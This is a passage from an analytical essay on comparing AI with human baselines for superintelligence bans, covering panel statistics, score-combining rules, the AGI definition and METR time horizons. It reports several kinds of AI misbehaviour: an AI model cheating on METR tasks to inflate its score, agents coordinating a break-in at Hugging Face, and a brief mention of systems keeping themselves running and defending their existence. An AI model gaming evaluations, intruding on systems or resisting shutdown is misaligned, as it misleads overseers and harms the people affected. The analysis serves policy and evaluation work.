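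Small panels make the human baseline noisy. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on maintaining industrial equipment, had nine practitioners answer 40 questions. They averaged 45%, and the best got 67.5%. If all nine had been equally skilled, the top score would still have been about 57% by chance. Seven of 29 AI models beat the best practitioner, but none by a statistically significant margin. Six were significantly better than the practitioners' average. An inspector could use this data to argue that AI had passed human level, and the developer could use it to argue that this hadn't been shown.

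*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), by Paskov, Wei and colleagues, reports similar problems from interviews with 16 researchers who run experiments comparing people who have an AI model with people who don't. One had wanted to study lawyers but settled for law students because lawyers cost too much. Nobody can recruit real terrorists or criminal hackers, so studies of misuse rely on students and professionals with quite different motives. Participants in control groups can also break the rules by using a chatbot.

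Outsiders often can't tell how well a developer chose its human participants and test conditions. One interviewee asked about published model reports, "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological skills, would have developers report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against the standard and found that developers gave many of the details inconsistently and a few not at all.

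These faults bias the comparison in different directions. Unqualified people, low pay and short deadlines lower the human score, so AI seems to reach human level sooner than it does. Choosing the best of several human attempts raises the human score and has the opposite effect.

### Three comparisons with skilled people

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) is probably the best-known attempt to compare AI with working professionals. It uses tasks supplied by professionals from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. These professionals had an average of 14 years' experience, and a typical task took seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation compared a human's work with a model's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. Later results raised the top figure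 to roughly 74%.

AI equals the professionals at a score slightly above the 50% that readers usually assume, because ties count in the model's favor. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, two equally good workers would each win or tie 60% of the time. Graders also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so much of the result depends on taste.

The professionals were better than average, too. OpenAI required at least four years' experience and a record of recognition and promotion, so matching them is harder than matching the typical practitioner. But the tasks also favored the models, because the instructions supplied all the necessary context. Real clients rarely do that, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context.

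Newer GDPval scores are less useful for comparing models with people. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version of the test, put Astra about 45 Elo points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Graders should therefore prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time, but this gap does not show whether either model is better than an accountant.

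In virology, AI's lead over the experts is much clearer. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all 322 questions in April 2026, and the model scored 52%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for Sol. Astra comfortably passed the expert reference score in OpenAI's similar test.

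The experts and the models did not answer the same set of questions. SecureBio often gives each expert only some of the questions, usually in their own field, which helps the experts but makes their scores less reliable. On another of its tests, World Class Biology, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. Someone who gets half of such questions right on average would get both right a quarter of the time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the human score on SecureBio's pathogen test has the same weakness. That report also scores its model on only the 107 virology questions that don't need images, so two published scores on the virology test may come from different sets of questions.

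The International Mathematical Olympiad looks like a cleaner contest because everyone faces the same six problems. At the 2026 event in Shanghai, systems from Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) both got full marks, according to an AFP report in ABC Color (*IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas*, 2026). A year earlier, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's systems had each earned 35 of 42 points (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores in 2026, NDTV reported.

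Seven of the 666 contestants, about 1%, also scored the maximum of 42, so the two systems were at roughly the 99th percentile. Because nobody can score higher, it is impossible to say whether the systems were better than those seven. The contestants are also an odd reference group for a law, because they are school students chosen through national competitions from a very large number of teenagers. A research mathematician would be a more natural comparison for most purposes.

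Working conditions also differed. The students had pen and paper and nine hours over two days. 钟 (2026) reported in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* that Huawei entered an agent built specifically for the competition, which could use software for symbolic algebra and geometric drawing. The setup can matter as much for a machine as for a person. EconoTimes reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, when the standard software connected it to the test, and 99.9% with a different connection.

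### The best of how many people?

Several proposed bans compare AI with the best humans. In practice, this means the best humans the testers recruit, so the standard will usually be higher when the panel is larger.

Suppose skill in a profession follows a normal distribution and testers recruit people at random. About 2.3% of people are more than two standard deviations (a measure of how widely skill varies) above the average. If a system is better than a fraction *p* of the profession, the chance that it beats all *n* members of a panel is *pⁿ*. The table gives the expected skill of a panel's best member and the chance that a system exactly two standard deviations above average would beat everyone on the panel.

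| People recruited | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | The same on a scale like IQ (average 100, standard deviation 15) | Chance that the system beats them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 123 | 79% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 138 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 149 | About 1 in 10 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 173 | Effectively none |

Every row describes the same system. Nearly 23,000 people in a profession of a million are better than it, yet it would usually outperform everyone on a panel of ten and so appear superhuman. A developer trying to avoid a ban on superhuman systems would therefore want a large panel, while a prosecutor would want a small one.

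A system that beats every expert on a panel may not beat everyone in the field. The reference score in OpenAI's virology test came from 36 virologists. The best of 36 randomly chosen virologists should be about 2.1 standard deviations above average, so a system that only just beat them all would still be worse than about 170 people in a profession of 10,000. Current models beat the experts by a wide margin and may well rank higher than that.

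Real panels are seldom random, and skill isn't always normally distributed. If a few people in a field are vastly better than their colleagues, the threshold rises faster with panel size than the table suggests. Careful selection also raises the threshold, since ten Olympiad medalists would set a higher standard than a thousand randomly chosen students. Chess avoids most of the problem because its rating system already identifies the best player, but there is no such ranking of surgeons, negotiators or biologists.

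A threshold set at a percentile would depend much less on the number of people tested than one set by the best performer. The 99th percentile of a profession is about 2.3 standard deviations above average however many people testers recruit, although a small panel would estimate it badly. A legislature that wanted to ban only systems better than the best individuals could choose a very high percentile and specify the population. It could no longer claim that the banned machine is better than everyone, but no test could prove that claim.

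### Humans with better tools

Any human baseline also depends on the tools people are allowed to use. The agent in the earlier example programs as well as a typical professional engineer, but engineers now use AI to write code. If the comparison allows their usual tools, an engineer could in principle use that very agent, and it would be hard for the agent to outperform a competent person using it. If the comparison forbids AI, it measures a way of working that many engineers have given up. *TasteVal* restricts AI use only partly. Its human experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code for them and for the systems under test.

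Paskov and colleagues found the same difficulty in experiments on how much AI helps people. These experiments compare AI users with a control group, whose own tools change as ordinary software gains AI features. One researcher they interviewed worried that this gradual shift could go unnoticed, a risk that the companies' fixed baselines reduce. People also get better at using AI. Another interviewee expected a complete novice to gain little from a model at first and perhaps succeed after six months' practice. A model that hasn't changed can therefore cross a company's threshold for "novice with help".

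Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem at the top of the scale by limiting the humans to 2010 technology. Their group of tens of thousands of experts is about the size of a research field or a large corporation. They count millions of copies of a model working together as one system, so the comparison can be between two groups.

Nobody could run that comparison as an experiment. Unsolved problems are a rough substitute, because they show what a field has failed to do over many years. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that produced a proof about when the equations of fluid flow can break down, in a version of the Navier–Stokes problem. If thousands of specialists had worked on that question for decades, the proof would be good evidence that AI can outperform a field on one task. But many open problems have attracted only a few people at a time, and mathematicians record their failures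 far more neatly than managers or diplomats do.

They also consider a test that needs no fixed tools. A system would count as superintelligent if it performed virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. They call this definition "human obsolescence" and think it sets a higher bar, perhaps much higher, because people may keep adding something useful long after a system has passed them individually. They prefer their first definition, partly because the second encourages people to overlook that somebody would still have to direct the system toward things humans want, even if people could add no intellectual work.

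The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's "centaur evaluations" (a chess term for a human playing with a computer's help) could put the test into practice. They score the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, and record how much computing power and human time each used. If an AI scored 80 alone and 90 with a specialist's help, people would still be useful. If it scored 90 with or without the specialist, they wouldn't be, at least for that task and that amount of time. A specialist might add nothing in an hour but a lot in a month, so a law would have to set the amount of time.

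A ban triggered only when AI makes humans obsolete would come late. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above every human expert on all four of its knowledge tests, but still needed human input because of its limited judgment and perspective. Sol therefore doesn't meet this threshold, although it could already give experts meaningful help with work that has dangerous uses, and an attacker would willingly supply the judgment it lacks.

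### A reference group for each danger

The right comparison depends on what the law is meant to prevent. A model could help someone plan a poisoning without being better than the world's best chemist, while comparing a model with the average adult's test scores reveals little about the risk of a takeover.

| Danger | Compare the system with | Conditions to fix |
|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a known weapon | The same kind of novice without the model | The tools of a set year; time to learn to use the model |
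| A skilled team designs a new weapon | The rare specialist the team lacks | Unpublished problems; the specialist's usual software |
| AI takes over AI research | A company's whole research staff | Equal computing power; cost and speed as well as quality |
| People can no longer check AI's work | The reviewers who would really do the checking | The volume of work and the deadlines they would face |
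| AI defeats human institutions | A large, alert organization | Its current defenses; the number of copies and their speed |
| AI replaces workers | A typical professional in the occupation | Normal tools, normal pay and incomplete instructions |

The rows imply very different thresholds. A system can be dangerous to a company's overworked reviewers while still being worse than the best expert in the field, so a ban meant to preserve supervision should not wait for top-human ability. A ban meant only to prevent a takeover could set its threshold higher, at the level of organizations, but it would need to consider the number of copies as well as their skill. Sanders and Casar's phrase "human cognitive performance" matches none of the rows exactly and comes closest to the last, though their main stated fear is loss of control.

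Defining the reference group in a statute would be fairly easy compared with defining intelligence. Drafters could name the occupation, the minimum experience, the tools and the time allowed, and require testers to publish the details specified in *STREAM*. Developers should probably not choose the panel, because a ban on superhuman systems would give them a reason to recruit top experts. A regulator that wanted to act early would have a reason to recruit amateurs, so a body with no stake in the result would have to choose.

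## Combining uneven abilities into one verdict

Even with the right people on the panel, testers get a separate comparison for each kind of task, and the model may be ahead in some and behind in others. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of an Epoch AI mathematics benchmark, according to OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. But it scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, in results that Anthropic published in November with its own Claude Fable 5.2.

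The index contains 240 freelance projects worth a total of $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Judges at the Center for AI Safety compare each AI result with a paid professional's work. Astra's work matched the professional's about one time in five.

A regulator could not simply average the two figures. The 97.6% is a share of correct answers and doesn't show how a mathematician would have done, while the 21% already includes a comparison with a professional. The regulator would first have to put every result on one scale, for example one on which a typical expert in each field scores 100. That step is shaky, because negotiating skill has no natural unit in which a system could be 60% better than an expert. The regulator would then still have to decide how to combine the scores.

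### Five rules and one set of scores

Suppose the law sets its threshold at 100, the score of a human expert, and a system scores 160 in hacking, 120 in biology, 95 in persuasion and 30 in managing long projects. Five simple rules for combining these scores lead to different verdicts.

| Rule | What counts | Result | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any domain | The highest score | 160 | Yes |
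| Every domain | The lowest score | 30 | No |
| Average | The sum of the scores, divided by four | 101 | Yes, barely |
| Harmonic mean | Four, divided by the sum of 1/160, 1/120, 1/95 and 1/30 | 68 | No |
| Count of domains | How many scores reach 100 | 2 of 4 | Only if half is enough |

The harmonic mean gives extra weight to weaknesses. A driver who covers four equal distances at 160, 120, 95 and 30 kilometers an hour averages 68, because the slow stretch takes more than half the time. This weighting suits work in which every part has to go well.

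Existing proposals use some of these rules. The companies' per-skill thresholds apply the any-domain rule to a short list of dangerous skills. Without such a list, the rule would ban chess programs. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude AlphaFold and AlphaGo from superintelligence because each is superhuman in only one field. The Statement on Superintelligence, with its "essentially all cognitive tasks", comes close to the every-domain rule. Hawley and Blumenthal's "most domains" is a counting rule, as is Sanders and Casar's "a broad range", though the latter gives no number.

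A developer could exploit either kind of mean. The company in the example could get below an average of 100 just by lowering its system's hacking score from 160 to 154, which would make the system hardly less dangerous. Raising an already high score has less effect on the harmonic mean. Doubling the hacking score to 320 would lift the average from 101 to 141 but the harmonic mean only from 68 to 72. However, the harmonic mean of four scores can never exceed four times the lowest, so a system with one score below 25 would stay legal however good it became at everything else.

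The same system can also get a different verdict depending on how the drafter divides up the fields. If the list treated hacking websites and hacking industrial equipment as two domains, both at 160, the average would rise to 113 and the system would pass in three of five domains, which is "most". If the list instead split long projects into two domains, both at 30, the average would fall to 87.

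Single-number indexes can hide large differences even when nobody is trying to exploit them. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.71 and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.48, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. But on the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 matched professionals on 15.8% of projects and GPT-5.5 (without the Pro label) on 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A threshold on Epoch's index would treat the two models alike, even though Fable 5 matched professionals on more than twice as many paid projects.

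### "A Definition of AGI" and its ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to settle the list of fields in advance. Its ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Most modern intelligence tests follow this theory. One version of it has sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones. Each of the remaining ten is worth up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

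| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These were still the latest official scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' website in August 2026, so newer models such as Astra have no official total.

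A fixed list of abilities makes manipulation harder. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, rates Hendrycks and colleagues' definition highly because a company cannot drop an ability after seeing how its model performs on it. The weights are more arbitrary. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

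Each ability can earn at most 10 points, so superhuman mathematics counts for no more than a well-educated adult's. A legal threshold of 100% would therefore require full marks in all ten abilities, while any lower threshold would let strengths make up for weaknesses. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gives a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, according to a note attached to Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. A system could score 95 with only half marks for storing memories. A system scoring 90 might store none, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would have a kind of amnesia despite its high total. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the score.

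This explains why two critics disagree about the definition. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the average lets a system appear general while failing completely at memory or reasoning. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, describes the same definition as one in which strengths cannot mask severe deficits. Fourati is right about the total scores models have earned, and Chojecki is right about the score at which the definition says AGI begins.

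Fourati recalculates the totals with rules that penalize weakness more. GPT-5 gets 58 on the plain average (a point above the published total), 16 on the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), and 0 on the harmonic mean. Because a single zero would make the whole product zero, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the geometric mean depends on which number he picks. With 1% of full marks instead, GPT-5 would have scored about 39.

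To avoid choosing one rule, Fourati averages the results over the range of rules from the plain average to the harmonic mean. GPT-5 then scores 24 and GPT-4 scores 7. He argues that these figures match other evidence better, because two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. That is thin support, since the puzzles test one kind of reasoning and later models have nearly mastered them, with OpenAI reporting 95.0% for Astra.

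Rules that penalize weakness can also make the combined score change suddenly. Fourati considers a model like GPT-5 whose score for storing memories rises from zero to 30% while its other scores stay the same. On the published figures, the plain average would rise from 57 to 60, but the harmonic mean would jump from 0 to about 49. A regulator who relied on the harmonic mean would see no progress for years and then a rise to about half the maximum score in one release.

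Percentile levels have not settled how to combine uneven abilities either. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 update of the DeepMind levels still places AI at "emerging", the lowest AGI level, and short of "competent". A model at that level can be more than halfway to AGI under another definition. Todd thinks the scheme is right to compare AI with skilled people, because employers hire specialists rather than random adults.

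Chojecki objects to measuring mental abilities and would measure results instead. His scale uses a weighted geometric mean to combine ten axes, including autonomy, planning, use of tools, coordination with others and economic output. (With equal weights, the four-skill system above would score 86.) He measures generality with a count. He sorts tasks into families, and the score depends on the share of families in which the system's average quality passes a set threshold.

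### Superiority in every family of tasks

A drafter who wanted proof that a system surpasses people could tighten that count by requiring the system to beat the experts in every family of tasks, by a statistically significant margin each time. This would be a testable version of "outperforms humans at essentially everything", and it would protect developers well. A system no better than people in at least one family would pass that family's test at most 5% of the time by the usual standard, so its chance of wrongly being placed above the threshold could not exceed 5%.

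The chance of missing a system that really is superior is much larger. Suppose there are twenty families, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting real superiority. If the tests are independent, the system passes all twenty with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Even if each test were 99% reliable, the system would fail at least one about 18% of the time. As with tic-tac-toe, no system could beat experts by a significant margin where they already score close to the maximum.

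Such a rule would be a poor trigger for stopping development, though it might suit a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove its case. A regulator would probably learn that a system was superhuman in every area long after it became so. Allowing one or two failures among the twenty would reduce this problem, but it would give developers a reason to choose which ones their systems fail.

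### A coder, a writer and a machine

Every rule so far scores a machine alone. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) shows how much that can mislead. It models an economy in which work requires both coding and writing. A coder has a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and a writer has the reverse. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skill in coding and their average skill in writing. One scenario includes an AI with a skill of 4 in both.

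| Worker or team | Coding | Writing | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Writer | 1 | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| AI | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coder and writer together | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Whether this AI has passed the humans depends on the rule used to compare them. It is more than twice as competent as either person on the harmonic mean but worse than both on the plain average. It does not beat either specialist at their own job, and the two of them working together outperform it. Imas and colleagues call the advantage of such teams "mosaic intelligence". They call an AI "minimal AGI" if it at least matches the average person working alone, in competence and in coordination, but does not exceed the best person at everything. An AI that scores 4 and 4 can therefore be minimal AGI while ordinary human teams still outperform it.

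The calculation looks worse for safety when the AI is the specialist. An AI with 9 in coding and 1 in writing would score 1.8, far below the human pair. Running a thousand copies would not help, because they would all share the same weakness. But pairing the AI with one human writer would raise the score to 5. If the AI's coding skill rose to 100, it would score only about 2 alone but about 9 with the same writer, nearly double the best human pair. Its own harmonic mean would barely change, even though it had become much more valuable to a partner.

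The partner could also be another machine, since the model allows teams of specialized AI systems. A company could combine two AI models with opposite weaknesses, each well below a legal threshold that applies to individual models. A rule for systems would have to cover everything the company runs together.

Some useful skills may not appear on the list. Imas and colleagues add two coordinators who score 1 in both coding and writing, the lowest scores in the economy, but total output rises from 165 to 182 because the coordinators help the specialists work together in larger teams. An AI that was mediocre at every listed task but very good at coordinating copies of itself could also come to dominate a large market. These results follow from the model's assumptions, and Imas and colleagues stress that they are not forecasts. One assumption is that a team's skills are the average of its members'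 skills. A real team would give each job to whoever does it best, which would fill gaps even better.

### Does a weak domain make a system safe?

A system can be weak in some areas and still be dangerous, as Astra was. It fell short of the professional on about four in five freelance projects, and OpenAI reports that it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the company's tests of professional work. OpenAI still classified it as Critical for hacking, because failing at freelance projects does not prevent a model from breaking into a browser. Hendrycks and colleagues do not treat their own score as a safety threshold either. They say the types of AI that could arrive before AGI include systems able to engineer a pandemic, attack critical infrastructure, or keep themselves running and defend their existence.

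Tools can fill some gaps. Storing long-term memories was GPT-5's worst ability, but Astra has a workaround in Codex, OpenAI's programming product, where it can keep notes during a long task and search its earlier work for details the notes left out. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of workaround a "capability contortion", in which a strength hides a weakness, and they argue that it produces a brittle illusion of generality. They describe models that keep whole projects in working memory, which they expect to fail on tasks that take days or weeks.

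Whether a model has real memory may matter to what counts as a mind, but a regulator has to ask what harm the model can do. If notes let a model carry out a month-long intrusion, the victim is harmed whether or not the model has real memory. If the notes fail after three days, the weakness does protect people, for now. A legal test should therefore allow the tools that users will have. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that *A Definition of AGI* does not specify whether a model may rely on prompting.

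People can also fill gaps in a machine's abilities, which matters most for misuse. A criminal who wants to empty bank accounts can do the planning, open the accounts and talk to the victims, so the machine needs only the skill the criminal lacks.

The case is stronger for a system that has to act alone against people trying to stop it. Planning, deception, hacking and memory might all be necessary, nobody else would supply a missing ability, and failure at any stage could end the attempt. The Remote Labor Index is some evidence that a weakness in one ability can also make a system fail at whole jobs. Astra is brilliant at mathematics but could not deliver most of the projects, because a client wants the complete product.

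The break-in at Hugging Face, which Imas and colleagues cite as an example of poor coordination, shows that a group of agents can carry out an attack despite that weakness. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and many of their plans rested on false beliefs about how the test would be graded. Some 700 of them still carried out an intrusion together, though poor coordination may have limited the damage.

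Weaknesses can also disappear quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5% at its launch in October 2025 to 41.3%. The Center for AI Safety paired the models it tested in July 2026 with better scaffolding, the software that directs a model and gives it tools, so part of that gain may not come from better models. On AutomationBench, Astra scored more than twice the 18.1% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A ban that waited for the weakest skill to reach human level would also begin only when the others were far above that level. Genewein and colleagues expect that the first system to match the median person across most tasks will already be superhuman at many of them.

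A drafter could deal with this by scoring each way a system might cause harm instead of the system as a whole. For each route to a disaster, testers would list the skills it requires, remove those that a partner or tool could readily supply, and take the system's lowest score on the rest. The law would apply if any route scored above the threshold.

| Route | What others supply | What the system must supply | Lowest score | Above 100? |
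|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal breaks into a company's network | Planning and targets | Hacking | 160 | Yes |
| A skilled group designs a pathogen | Laboratory work and management | Biology | 120 | Yes |
| A person and the system run a long fraud | Management | Hacking and persuasion | 95 | No, narrowly |
| The system runs the same fraud alone | Nothing | Hacking, persuasion and managing long projects | 30 | No |

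This system scores barely above the threshold on the average and well below it on the harmonic mean. When each route to harm is considered separately, the system is clearly dangerous if a criminal or a skilled group uses it, but still limited when it acts alone. A legislator could leave it legal if they cared only about loss of control, but not if they cared about misuse.

The method depends on someone thinking of the routes, which is also the main weakness of the companies' lists. It requires a judgment about what a partner can supply, and that judgment can go out of date even if the model never changes. For example, a better note-taking program might raise the system's score for long projects from 30 to 100. Fraud that the system runs alone would then score 95, the same as with a human manager.

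## Best attempt or typical attempt

The scores in the last example were single numbers, but a model that tries the same task ten times may succeed three times and fail seven. A ban on systems that exceed human experts therefore has to specify whether it covers systems that beat experts occasionally or only those that do so reliably.

### How the success rate changes METR's figures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the best-known measure that addresses this choice, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes at a given success rate.

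METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's 50% horizon. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that software can check. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model usually works several times faster than a person.

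Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The gap may be wider, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, METR estimates just under 12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. If a law covered models that can do a professional's full day of work, Opus 4.6 would meet that threshold at a 50% success rate but fall far short of it at 80%.

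The horizon at any other success rate *p* follows from a formula that METR (2026) published in March: *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β). Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6, which gives this range:

| Success rate | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 480 hours, or twelve working weeks | Extrapolated |
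| 50% | 12 hours | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 70 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | 18 minutes | Extrapolated |
| 99% | 19 seconds | Extrapolated |

The top and bottom rows go far beyond what METR's tasks can test. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Still, the table shows how much depends on the percentage a drafter chooses.

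Even the published figures are rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. The interval is wide partly because METR has few very long tasks. Equal ratios between horizons also don't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both published figures for Opus 4.6 are above that range, so the tenfold gap between them reflects a real difference in difficulty.

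METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but gives no success rate. If the figure is a 50% horizon, the models still fail half the time on tasks of that length.

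Success rates also fall when the work is less tidy than a benchmark. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Naam (2026) finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of that gap may come from company staff giving agents tasks that nobody could complete as described, an objection Naam discusses.

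### Tasks a model solves always, sometimes or never

A 50% success rate can mean that a model has an even chance on every task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the others. METR's results fall between these extremes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So it solved about a third of these tasks reliably, about half on a typical attempt, and about two-thirds at least once.

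*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses two scores for agents that operate ordinary software. Capability is the average success rate over all runs, and reliability is the share of tasks an agent solves on every run. The τ-benchmark, which tests agents on retail and airline customer service, uses a similar repeated-run score. According to the survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), it showed that the agents of the time struggled with consistency.

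*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency by whether an agent gets the same result on each run, and also by whether it takes similar steps and spends similar amounts of money, since an auditor has trouble checking an agent that reaches the right refund through different steps each time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before testing starts and running more tests where mistakes would be more serious. It reports each measure separately instead of combining them into one score.

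These studies count inconsistent success as a defect because they mostly serve companies that want to know whether they can depend on an agent. A regulator worried about dangerous skills would count the tasks GPT-5 solved only sometimes as things it can do.

### Thirty tries and a hundred steps

A model that succeeds at a task on 10% of its attempts has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts, because the chance that all 30 fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. By the same arithmetic, a model that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 96% chance of failing at least once in 30 attempts.

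The 96% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. If a 10% success rate means that the model always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, thirty attempts are no better than one. Real models fall between these extremes, as GPT-5's results suggest, so 96% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

Someone also has to recognize which attempts succeeded, and the rarer the successes, the more accurate the check must be. If a model succeeds on 100 of 1,000 attempts, a check that accepts every success and 5% of failures will also accept 45 wrong answers, so an accepted answer is right 69% of the time. If the model succeeds on only 1% of attempts, an accepted answer is right about 17% of the time.

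Long tasks have the opposite problem. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete nine out of ten such tasks without an error, it would need to get about 99.9% of the steps right.

That calculation assumes that any error ruins the job. An agent that notices and repairs nine errors out of ten effectively has the 99.9% reliability per step that it needs. Starting again also helps, because five independent attempts, each with a 37% chance of success, give a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. Reliability per step matters most when the agent can neither repair an error nor retry the job.

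### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns functions that use polynomials, formulas built from addition and multiplication, to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. It says that if such a function's Jacobian determinant, a certain combination of its rates of change, is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function can undo it. In 2026 Anthropic's model Fable helped find a counterexample, which shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

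A reader can check the counterexample quickly because it takes only algebra. They compute the determinant, see that it is constant, and confirm that the function sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. The counterexample would still disprove the conjecture if the model had produced thousands of worthless candidates first, so an average over all its attempts would be almost useless as a measure of what it had achieved.

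Few tasks can be checked so well. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours, far outside the reliable range, if it counted them as successes. A regulator who measures peak performance would first have to decide how to count such attempts, since more attempts give a model more chances to cheat.

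Other work has no automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI in METR's November update, and that METR's staff found none of them useful. More attempts might have produced a good one, but a person would have had to read every failure to find it.

### When each kind of performance matters

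These cases suggest that peak performance matters when failures have little consequence and someone can recognize success, while reliability matters when one mistake ends the attempt.

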